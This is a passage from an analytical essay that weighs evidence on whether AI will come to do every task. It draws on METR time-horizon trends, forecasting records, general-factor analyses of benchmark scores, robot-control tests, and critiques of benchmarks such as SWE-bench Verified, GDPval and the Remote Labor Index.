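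An error that grows with the length of the task would matter more, because it would change the slope of the trend. Most of the longer tasks in METR's earlier set had only estimated times, and if those estimates are too high or too low, METR may have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025. ErnestScribbler raises a related worry that if more skilled people attempted the harder tasks, their quick times would make those tasks seem shorter than they are. The public data isn't enough to tell whether this happened.

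In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) examines a different assumption, that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Data from 228 tasks and 26 models don't fit this assumption well. Tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30, so raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If models improved steadily, their horizons would grow quickly through the short range and then seem to slow down. But the best models had passed 30 minutes by early 2025, and horizons have doubled at least as fast since then, so the similar difficulty of short tasks can't explain the recent pace.

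### How past forecasts turned out

Horizons have grown from two seconds to about a working week, a factor of roughly 72,000. A smooth trend over such a large range is less likely to be a coincidence than one over a factor of two or three. People can also score the forecasts, because they include a value and a date.

Ajeya Cotra made one such forecast in January 2026, shortly before joining METR. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), the long-run trend implied a horizon of slightly less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised this to 24 hours in case the trend had sped up, and gave a 60% chance that the horizon would be between about 15 and 40 hours. By early March, METR had already measured a horizon of about 12 hours. The working week in November's update is at the top of Cotra's range and about twice the long-run trend's figure.

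Some expectations have been too high. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) reports having seen reasonable arguments that horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5 reached less than a third of that. Greenblatt calculated that horizons were doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 historically. Progress was therefore faster than before, but there was no very large jump.

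A handful of forecasts over a year or two is a short record. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* names the lack of forecasts with known outcomes as one of the field's main weaknesses.

Trends that relate performance to computation instead of time have held up well so far. A language model's "loss" measures how badly it predicts text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that loss falls as a power law in the amount of computation used in training, and that patterns of this kind, called scaling laws, held over more than seven orders of magnitude. In their data, ten times as much computation cut the loss by about 11%. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. That was an impressive extrapolation of loss, but OpenAI said that some of the model's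 abilities were still hard to predict.

The longest record comes from other technologies. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Béla Nagy, J. Doyne Farmer and colleagues collected the costs and production levels of 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and solar panels. For each past year, they fitted several rules to the data up to that year and compared the forecasts with later costs. The most accurate rule was Wright's law, in which costs fall by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. A general form of Moore's law, in which costs fall by a fixed percentage each year, was almost as accurate. The two are hard to tell apart because production usually grew exponentially too.

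Farmer and François Lafond then studied how the errors grow, in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016). In their simplest model, the logarithm of cost changes by a steady amount each year, plus a random shock whose effect is permanent. With m years of data, the typical error in a forecast τ years ahead is roughly:

error ≈ K√(τ + τ²/m)

K is the typical size of one year's shock. The first term under the root represents future shocks, which accumulate. The second represents the forecaster's error in estimating the trend, which recurs every year and eventually makes this term larger than the first.

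Kwa and colleagues had about six years of data. Suppose, for illustration, that a typical year's shock multiplies or divides the horizon by 1.5. The formula then gives a typical error of a factor of 1.5 one year ahead, 2.8 at four years, 4 at six and 11 at twelve. A forecast for next year could therefore be quite useful even if one for 2038 was nearly worthless.

When Farmer and Lafond tested a refined version on 53 technologies, the errors grew about as fast as it predicted. This is good evidence that such trends often persist, but the sample favours technologies that succeeded. Farmer and Lafond left out 13 that had not clearly improved, and people rarely keep long records of technologies that failed early. Most of the data also concern the cost of making something that already worked. Solar panels could become cheaper every year without doing anything new, whereas an AI model with a longer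 time horizon has to succeed at tasks that earlier models usually failed.

### S-curves

Many kinds of growth follow an S-curve, which looks exponential at first and then levels off. In early 2026 Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data fit this pattern too. They fitted an S-curve to the data and found that the point of fastest growth had already passed. They wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not to make their own forecast.

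METR considers an S-curve a poor fit because it has seen no sign of growth slowing down. It adds that with only the left side of the curve to go on, small differences in the data lead to wildly different ceilings. A little algebra shows why. Let E be the horizon that an exponential trend gives for some date, and let L be the ceiling. An S-curve with the same early growth gives:

h = E/(1 + E/L)

If E is 5 hours, h is 4.8 hours with a ceiling of 100 hours and 5.0 hours with a ceiling of 10,000 hours. No measurement with an interval like the one for Claude Opus 4.5 could distinguish between the two ceilings, although one is less than a working month and the other is about five working years.

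Growth is fastest when E equals L, and the horizon is then half its ceiling. So if an S-curve for the horizon itself had reached that point when the best models were at five hours, its ceiling would be ten hours. Models went well beyond ten hours during 2026, which is strong evidence against any fit with a ceiling that low.

It doesn't count against a higher ceiling. METR's point about the left side of the curve also applies to its own trend, because data that can't show where a ceiling is can't rule one out. At most, the data can show that growth hadn't slowed by the last measurement.

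A trend can also outlast the methods behind it. Even if progress from each method follows an S-curve, the overall curve can keep rising if a new method takes over as the old one levels off. That requires new methods to arrive in time, and in the history of AI they have sometimes been decades late.

### Trends that speed up

Recent breaks in AI trends have mostly been accelerations, although critics of extrapolation usually warn of slowdowns. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index and found that the best score grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before. Growth in METR's time horizons also sped up that year, by about 40%. Both changes roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and with more training by trial and error.

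Epoch AI did not find the acceleration on every benchmark it examined. On WeirdML V2, which gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a single straight line fitted the results best. Companies may not have aimed their new training methods at that kind of task, which would explain the difference. Whether a forecaster saw an acceleration would therefore have depended on which benchmark they followed.

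On 5 November 2026, METR published the results of eleven weeks of research inside Anthropic. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Its main measure, Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index, was growing 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4.

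METR also tentatively guessed that AI's own help with the research accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. Outsiders can't check this guess well. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

*dprkay's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, suggests another pattern that fits the public points, in which scores jumped once, when Anthropic introduced a larger class of model called Mythos, and then grew 1.63 times as fast as before. Separating the jump from the faster growth matters for forecasting because only the faster growth might continue. METR's analysis counts against a jump alone, but not against a jump combined with a smaller acceleration.

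Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI must be speeding up researchers' work if METR is right. A model's abilities depend on how much computing power goes into training and on how efficiently the training uses it. Growth in computing power has not sped up enough to explain the change, so efficiency must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. But researchers need computers for experiments as well as time to think. If the two contribute equally, working s times as fast speeds up efficiency gains by a factor of only √s, so researchers must work four to nine times as fast to speed up those gains two to three times. Cotra raises this estimate to about ten times, because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally estimate that they work about twelve times as fast.

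The estimate depends heavily on the equal split. If researchers' work contributed only a third, the same calculation would give 8 to 27 times instead of 4 to 9.

Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR found no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) This argument deserves to be taken seriously because it identifies a cause for the trend. But it requires the acceleration to continue, and the evidence for acceleration covers only about a year. METR points out that in the AI Futures Project's model, changing the assumption about how much harder or easier each successive doubling becomes can move the predicted arrival of the first fully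 automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

### From software tasks to every task

Even a perfect forecast of METR's trend would not by itself show that AI will do every task. If the 50% horizon reaches a working month in 2027, any conclusion about nursing, teaching or running a company would still need a premise connecting success at METR's tasks with success at those.

METR itself says that a two-hour horizon does not mean AI can do every intellectual task that a person new to the job could do in two hours, because "Our task distribution is primarily composed of software engineering, machine learning, or cybersecurity tasks." It also denies that an eight-hour horizon would let AI automate every job. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter when models had to use a computer by looking at the screen. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the critic Ramez Naam (2026) finds a similar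 gap within AI companies. He calculates that extrapolated 80% horizons are 33 times as long as those OpenAI observes in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's.

Even within software, growth in the 50% horizon doesn't show that AI will eventually succeed at every task. If a tenth of software tasks, at every length, needed something that no model has, success at the rest could improve until the 50% horizon reached a century, and AI would still fail at one task in ten. METR's curve can't represent this, because it assumes that success approaches 100% as tasks get shorter. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which has grown at a similar rate, but says that it would need far more tasks to measure a 99% horizon.

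The November update began to test tasks that need judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results come from a single date, so they don't show whether AI is catching up. If it is improving at such tasks as fast as it is at software, it may fail at them for only a few more years. The trend in software can't show whether it is, so METR would have to repeat the tests on later models.

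## Do AI abilities rise together?

If one underlying ability drove success at every kind of task, the trend in software would be a good guide to the rest. Improving that ability would also raise a model's scores in mathematics, law and medicine, and each success would be evidence about untried tasks. If the abilities are separate, cognitive tasks are a mixed group, and success at coding may be as poor a guide to success at childcare as jadeite is to nephrite, the other mineral called jade.

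Psychologists have debated the same question about people for more than a century. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed that a single general intelligence, *g*, explains the pattern. Researchers now apply his method to AI, using models in place of people and benchmarks in place of mental tests.

### One dimension behind many benchmarks

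Suppose that model i has general ability gᵢ. Its score on benchmark j is then:

zᵢⱼ = aⱼgᵢ + eᵢⱼ

Both z and g are measured in standard deviations from the average model. The loading aⱼ is how strongly benchmark j depends on general ability, and eᵢⱼ is everything else that affects the score. If the e's for different benchmarks are uncorrelated with each other and with g, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings. Two benchmarks with loadings of 0.85 would have a correlation of about 0.72, and general ability would account for about 72% of the variance in models' scores on each.

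AI models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. Epoch AI compared about 15 benchmarks in pairs and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means that two benchmarks rank the models in the same order and 0 means that their rankings are unrelated. Pairs from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, had a median of 0.68, not far below the 0.79 for pairs from the same category. If abilities in different categories were unrelated, we would expect a median much nearer zero.

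Several studies have measured how much of the variance in AI models' test scores a single dimension can account for. In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found 66% for 591 models on 12 tests. Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found 90% for 19 models on five well-known benchmarks. Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026) used a July 2026 leaderboard and found 79% for 96 model configurations on 12 benchmarks, four of which imitate paid work. (A configuration is a model at one setting of how long it reasons.) The comparable figure for human test-takers is typically 40% to 60%, so AI looks more unified than people by this measure.

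The figure depends on which tests are included. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a figure of only about half for a set that includes video, computer use and a factory-building game. Researchers also disagree about how many separate abilities there are. Kearns, in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), describes an earlier study of 29 models that found three (language modelling, comprehension and reasoning). Another group found eight in 60 models. Zhu thinks part of the disagreement comes from the rules statisticians use to decide how many factors to keep.

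### Why the correlations may mislead

Among schoolchildren, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age, but bigger feet don't improve vocabulary. AI abilities may rise together for a similar reason. Krakauer points out that early models were bad at everything and late ones are good at everything. He adds that companies train their models on much the same text from the internet and tune them to the same well-known benchmarks.

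Release dates alone could produce correlations as high as the observed ones. If two skills were connected only because companies keep improving both, and release date accounted for 70% of the variance in each, their correlation would be 0.7, almost exactly what Epoch AI found. Among models released in the same month, the correlation would be zero.

Zhu tested this by subtracting from each score the part that release date predicts. The main factor's share of the benchmarks' common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. With so few models, the true drop could be anywhere from zero to about 33 percentage points, so it is hard to say how much of the factor is due to release date. But one factor still dominated after the adjustment, which suggests that something besides the date makes models good at many things at once. It might be a general ability, or it might be money, since a company that can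 afford more computing power and data can improve on every benchmark it cares about.

Krakauer suspects that the general factor is breaking up. On four benchmarks, it accounted for 92% of the variance among models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among those released after reasoning models arrived in September 2024. The second figure comes from four models, which he acknowledges is far too few. Zhu's larger and later sample still has one dominant dimension, so I would not rely much on Krakauer's result yet.

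A more serious limitation is that these methods can't detect a task that no model can do. They rely on differences between models' scores, and there are none when every model scores zero. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) gave six leading models 85 visual puzzles. On the five that involved counting tangled loops, every model scored zero and the three human participants made no mistakes. Adding those five puzzles to Zhu's data would leave the general factor exactly as strong. Over the whole exam, the best model, GPT-5.5, solved 9 puzzles (11%), while people averaged 96%. The models also tended to solve different puzzles from one another, which would be unexpected if a single visual ability separated the good models from the bad. These models are older than GPT-6, and newer ones may do better.

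Two abilities can also rise together while one stays far below the other. Suppose three successive models solve 50%, 70% and 90% of a set of math problems, and load 1%, 2% and 3% of the dishes into a dishwasher. The two scores are perfectly correlated, which is a reason to expect the next model to be better at loading dishes, but not to expect that any model will ever be good at it.

### Deep or contingent

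Epoch AI's essay describes two worlds that would produce roughly the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one ability determines performance on tasks that look unrelated, and all a company can do is raise that ability. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but companies work on each of them because customers want them all.

AI abilities have risen separately at some times and together at others. AlphaGo beat the best human Go players but could do nothing else. Yet early language models trained to predict ordinary web text overtook specialized programs on one language task after another, without being trained specifically for those tasks.

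The essay's own evidence is a second, weaker dimension that remains after the general one is removed. It picks out models that are good at long computer tasks but worse at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and without a similar effort in mathematics, its models were not exceptional at it. The essay counts this as slight evidence for the contingent world. Claude has since helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so the weakness in mathematics didn't last, but this may be because Anthropic worked on mathematics or because better general ability improved it too.

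Which of these worlds we live in matters a lot for the claim that AI will do every task. In the deep world, progress would reach even tasks that no company has thought about, whereas in the contingent world somebody has to pay for every percentage point on every benchmark. AI might still come to do nearly everything in the contingent world, because companies have a great deal of money and their methods work on many kinds of data. But the prediction would depend on continued investment, and it would be weakest for work that is rare or hard to collect data on.

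### How uneven the abilities are

METR has compared time horizons in several domains and found similar exponential trends at very different levels. It expects horizons for all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. The longest horizons are above those for software, and the shortest are below them. In Epoch AI's example, AI can quickly find information in texts that most people would need days to read, but it had trouble with simple computer tasks that take a person about two minutes.

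If the trends are parallel, domains with shorter horizons should reach software's current level later. A domain whose horizon is a hundredth of software's is 6.6 doublings behind, which is nearly four years at METR's older pace of seven months per doubling, or two years at the recent pace of 3.6 months. METR's comparison is therefore fairly good news for people who expect AI to spread to other kinds of work. But it can cover only domains where someone can score the results, and the others may not follow the same curve.

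Large gaps also appear within tasks that people find easy. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions in groups of four close variants. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Each original question had to be easy to explain and easy for people, and at least one of five leading models had to get it wrong at least once in four tries.

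The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also measured how often a model was right on every repeated try and variant, and the same five averaged 86% on this measure of consistency. The weakest models scored up to 80 points lower on consistency than on being right at least once.

Part of that drop is arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time, with its mistakes falling at random, will get four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time. And the five best models could find a right answer in every group of variants when they had several chances. So the exam mostly shows that these models are unreliable, and reveals few if any tasks they can't do. Unreliability still matters a lot to anyone who wants to leave a model unsupervised, since a system that gets one case in 30 wrong will make several mistakes a day.

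Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting models reason for longer helped far less with pictures than with text. If a single ability determined performance on every task, extra reasoning should help with both.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found the same weakness using tests that psychologists give to patients. In one test, a player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and tries not to look twice in a box that can't hold one. In one version, GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 when it saw the boxes only as pictures, and 0.99 when the pictures came with a written description that added no new information. People did about equally well either way. On pattern puzzles, people got 81% right with pictures and about 44% with text, while the models tended to do better with text. The human groups were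 small, and the best AI models are now newer than those tested. The study also found one general factor across 156 models on ten standard benchmarks, so a strong general factor can evidently exist alongside a basic weakness.

### A humanoid robot with a language model in charge

Physical work tests how far a language model's abilities extend, though many definitions of a cognitive task exclude it. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. A model controls it by writing and running code. For each of ten tasks, the model gets five practice rounds and can keep only its own notes and programs from them. It then attempts the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details.

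OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation attempt. Astra also succeeded every time at playing a given melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart from a conveyor. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models together got five dishes into the rack, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine.

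A person who could do the first three would have no trouble with the laundry. Laundry may be harder for a model because clothes change shape when handled, although the results don't establish this. The tools a model has also matter. In earlier tests with robots, Anthropic found that models mostly failed when they had to control the joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a ready-made controller. Whether a language model can do the laundry may therefore depend on what else is in the robot.

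### Chilson and Schwitzgebel against a single scale

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that there is no single ladder from narrow systems through human-level intelligence to superintelligence, though people often picture AI climbing one. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and they call it more general the wider the range of goals and environments. A system can be good at one goal in one environment and bad at another goal elsewhere, and there are a vast number of combinations. Measuring intelligence with one number would mean listing the kinds of task, giving each a weight and adding up the scores. One way of doing this might give a system a score of 3.56, but an equally sensible way would give a quite different score, because no fact makes one set of weights correct.

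We can't base the weights on human abilities either. People are good at language and bad at holding many things in mind, and they can't navigate by echolocation, so they would do badly on a test based on dolphins' abilities. Chilson and Schwitzgebel therefore call AI a "strange intelligence", which they expect to combine superhuman skill with errors that few people would make, sometimes within the same domain.

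They argue that enthusiasts can't infer broad, humanlike ability from a high score on one task or a narrow range of tasks, such as an IQ test. In people, a good IQ score may go along with other abilities, but this may not hold for AI. They also argue that sceptics can't infer from a bizarre mistake that a system lacks broad ability. For example, engineers can make a program mislabel a photograph by altering it in ways that no person would notice. Experiments have shown that such programs are responding consistently to real features of the image that people can't see, so these mistakes don't prove, as critics have claimed, that the programs never understood anything. People also make mistakes when they see optical illusions, and we still consider them intelligent.

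The second consequence seems right to me, since some models miscount coffee mugs but can still prove theorems. The first needs a qualification. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that a single scale loses a great deal of information to the extent that abilities correlate weakly, but among language models on standard benchmarks they correlate strongly. Someone who knows a model's scores on eleven of Zhu's benchmarks can make a decent guess at the twelfth. However, the correlations can't supply weights for tasks that no benchmark covers, so the argument about weights still holds.

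They also predict that people will probably keep some advantages for as long as human and machine architectures differ. That doesn't follow from the unevenness of AI abilities. A pocket calculator works nothing like a person doing sums, but people don't beat it at any kind of ordinary sum. If all of a machine's abilities keep rising, even its weakest could end up above ours while its abilities remain as uneven as before.

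### By the standards applied to people

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that, "by reasonable standards", we already have artificial systems that are generally intelligent (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). They ask for fair comparisons that don't favour human ways of doing things.

There is a strong case that current models are generally intelligent. People call one another generally intelligent although nobody can do every job. A fine surgeon may be unable to program or speak a second language. These models prove theorems, write working software, translate between dozens of languages and explain tax law, which is a wider range than any one person has. Weak vision needn't count against them, since a blind mathematician is as generally intelligent as a sighted one, and neither need the lack of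 good hands. On an exam that Kelly and colleagues built from questions that models had got wrong, the best models still answered at least 96% correctly. Nobody would hesitate to call a person who did all this generally intelligent.

But people apply such standards to one another with a lot of background knowledge. A law examiner doesn't check whether candidates can count the mugs on a table, because the examiner knows from long experience of people that practically everyone who can pass a law exam can also do that. People have much less experience of AI models, and some of it, like the dishwasher example, is evidence against making the same inference. So even if a person and a model gave identical answers in an exam, the examiner would be right to draw different conclusions about what else they can do.

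Some of this dispute is about words. Chen and colleagues think that AI already counts as general intelligence, while Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny that there is any definite threshold for it. Both positions are compatible with the benchmark data. Even if Chen and colleagues are right, it doesn't follow that AI will be able to do every task.

### Predicting a score before the test

A kind of task that no company has trained for could help distinguish the deep world from the contingent one. In the deep world, a model's general ability should predict its score the first time anyone tests it on such a task. In the contingent world, scores should be poor, or at least unrelated to general ability, until a company sets out to improve them. Epoch AI's essay proposes roughly this test, using an unusual benchmark that has not leaked into anyone's training data. The essay says the main obstacle is that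 outsiders don't know what the models were trained on, so they can't tell what would be unusual for them.

Zhu ran a weaker version, leaving out one of the four benchmarks of paid work at a time and predicting its scores from the other eleven benchmarks. The plain average of the eleven accounted for 77% of the variance in the missing scores, compared with 46% for a prediction from release date and scale alone. Using three factors instead of one average raised the 77% only to 81%. This is good evidence that the shared dimension reflects more than release date. But the other three benchmarks of paid work stayed among the eleven, and companies may well have been working on all twelve. Zhu didn't run the harder test of leaving out all four at once. *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) instead examines whether a written description of a new benchmark is enough to forecast a model's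 score on it.

Robot control is the closest so far to a new kind of task. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, reports that an OpenAI employee gave the first GPT-6 model a cheap robot arm and some paintbrushes in September, and that it painted a good picture of the Golden Gate Bridge by its fifth attempt. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) compares 21 language models on coding and robot control and finds a rank correlation of 0.81. Some correlation is expected, because the models control the robots by writing code.

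Playground then fitted a line to the models released before October and checked the later ones against it. Gemini 4 Carbon and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored close to the line. GPT-6.2 Astra was 382 points above it, which on Playground's scale means about nine times the predicted odds of outscoring a rival on the same benchmark. Claude Fable 5.2 was 190 points above, or about three times the predicted odds. A measure of general intelligence didn't explain the gap either. Playground, which sells evaluations to robot companies, suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic trained these models specifically for robots, though it can't confirm this from public results. If Playground is right, general ability explains part of the two models' performance and deliberate training explains the rest, so the real world would be somewhere between the deep world and the contingent one.

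The companies could test more directly whether abilities rise together by training two copies of a model in the same way, giving only one of them practice at a new kind of task, and checking whether its scores rise on unrelated tasks. Outsiders could choose several kinds of task that have little in common and publish their predictions before anyone runs a model on those tasks. They would have to predict the scores as well as the order of the models, because a ranking of nine models can be correct even if all of them fail at doing laundry.

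## Are the tasks on which AI is tested a fair sample?

Researchers can measure AI only on tasks that have been turned into tests, and those tasks aren't chosen at random from all the work people do. They are therefore not a "fair selection" in Broad's sense. High scores on them don't show that AI can do even most tasks, because the untested ones may be harder for AI.

### How a task becomes a test

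Grading by hand is expensive, so test designers favour tasks that a program can score. They also favour short tasks with complete instructions, because they usually pay people to do the same tasks for comparison, and those people must be able to start without months of background. These choices are sensible, but they leave out work like calming an angry customer or deciding which product a company should build next.

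Kwa and colleagues list five ways in which METR's time-horizon tasks differ from real work:

- A program scores every task, so the tasks are less open-ended and rarely call for value judgements.
- No task involves cooperating or competing with anyone else.
- Few tasks require careful use of a limited resource.
- Very few punish a single mistake, whereas one blunder can lose a game of chess.
- The surroundings rarely change unless the AI changes them.

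To see how much such differences matter, they rated all but their shortest tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness". Models did worse on messy tasks than on tidy ones that take people equally long, but improved at similar rates on both. Messiness therefore seems to delay success rather than permanently prevent it. However, even the messiest tasks had to be scorable by a program, so the comparison doesn't cover work that isn't.

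The tasks also require little context, the knowledge of a project that experienced employees have and outsiders lack. Kwa and colleagues gave five real problems from METR's own code to the people who maintained that code and to skilled contractors. The maintainers were 5 to 18 times as fast. One bug took a maintainer 5 minutes to fix and a contractor 81. The AI models performed about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict.

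Five problems are a very small sample, but if the ratio is typical, an insider would need between 7 and 24 minutes for a task that takes a contractor two hours. A model with a two-hour horizon would be much less useful to an experienced team than one would expect from that figure. This difference too may only delay AI's progress. Kwa and colleagues note that new employees need about a month to become productive, so an AI system that could handle month-long tasks might pick up the context for itself.

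### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

For a year and a half, AI companies reported their coding progress on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model reads a description of a problem and changes the code, and the change passes if it satisfies tests that the model can't see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for abandoning the benchmark that February.

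The best score on the benchmark had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wondered whether the models or the benchmark itself was the cause. Its engineers examined 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some hidden tests required a particular function name or checked for fixes that the problem description never mentioned.

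That makes about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved every sound problem would have scored about 84%, unless it could infer what the hidden tests required.

Some models could solve these problems because they had seen the answers. The problems and their solutions were public, and companies train models on public code. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of some problems or their solutions from memory. When given only a problem's identification number, Gemini 3 Flash produced the description and the correct fix. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone.

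Flawed tests make a model look worse than it is and leaked answers make it look better, but the score alone doesn't show which error is larger. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* later estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks are also broken. Claude Fable 5 scored 80% on SWE-Bench Pro, so if that estimate is right, the model must have passed some of the broken tasks.

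Even a sound test checks only whether code works. Software projects have maintainers, who decide which changes to merge into the official version. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), maintainers reviewed changes that AI agents had written between mid-2024 and late 2025 and that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified. They would have rejected roughly half, so a score of 60% would mean that about 30% of a model's changes were good enough to merge as first submitted. METR doesn't call this a fundamental limit, because the agents couldn't revise their changes in response to a reviewer's comments, as human developers usually can.

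### FrontierCode

Cognition, which sells an AI coding agent, built a benchmark based on whether a project's maintainers would merge the code. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version, released in June. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote 150 tasks, spending more than 40 hours on each, and specified what they would require before merging a change. A solution that fails any essential requirement scores zero. The others are scored on how many further standards they meet, such as readable code.

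One task asks for a new function that prints every warning message in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. The program behaved correctly, but if someone later changed where the function sends its output, only the first line of the warning would go to the new place. So the solution failed under the maintainer's rules.

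On the 50 hardest tasks in the first version of FrontierCode, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best score at launch, 13.4%. Claude Fable 5 soon scored about 30% on them, according to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*. In October, Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0, which also tests whether a maintainer would merge the change. Fable 5.2 had the best score on it, 49.1%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). It is a different test, so the rise from 30% to 49.1% doesn't measure progress. But the rise from 13.4% to about 30% on the first version is good evidence that models were merely late in learning to write code that maintainers accept.

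### One model, two tests of paid work

On two other benchmarks, both based on paid work, the same model got very different results. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did at least as well as a professional on 84.9% of tasks in GDPval, but on only 6.3% of projects in the Remote Labor Index.

For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) chose 44 well-paid, mostly digital occupations from the nine largest sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into 1,320 tasks, such as writing a report or building a spreadsheet. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the AI's work with the professional's without being told which was which.

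In 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of these comparisons. Less than a year later, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5. Two equally good professionals would each win or tie somewhat more than half the time, so GPT-5.5 was probably better at these tasks than the people who wrote them.

Later models do even better. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored 1,494 points and Claude Fable 5 scored 1,760 on GDPval-AA v2, a version of the test that ranks models on the Elo scale used in chess. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports that Claude Opus 5 has since reached 1,861. On the usual Elo scale, its 367-point lead over GPT-5.5 means that a grader would prefer its work about eight times out of nine.

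The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs, tests AI on complete projects that clients had bought on the freelance platform Upwork. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports that 550 projects were collected and 240 were included in the benchmark. The projects include architectural plans, 3D models, animated advertisements, music and data analysis. The median project took a freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

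The projects are longer than GDPval's tasks, but that probably doesn't explain the low scores. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that models succeed about as often on projects that took people a long time as on short ones. The kind of work seems to matter more. Many of the projects require a model to operate graphical software and notice what looks wrong, while much of GDPval consists of documents and spreadsheets. The standards also differ. GDPval's experts only say which of two pieces of work they prefer, and neither has to be ready for a client.

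Here too the scores have risen quickly. The best score was 2.5% when the index came out, and Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% less than a year later. Part of the rise comes from better conditions. The early models had $30 to spend on each project, while Fable 5 had $150, a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI agent that criticized its drafts. An employer could provide all of this too, so the improvement is real, and it suggests that AI just needs more time to master this work. But 15.8% is still far from 100%, and nobody has shown that scores will keep rising as fast.

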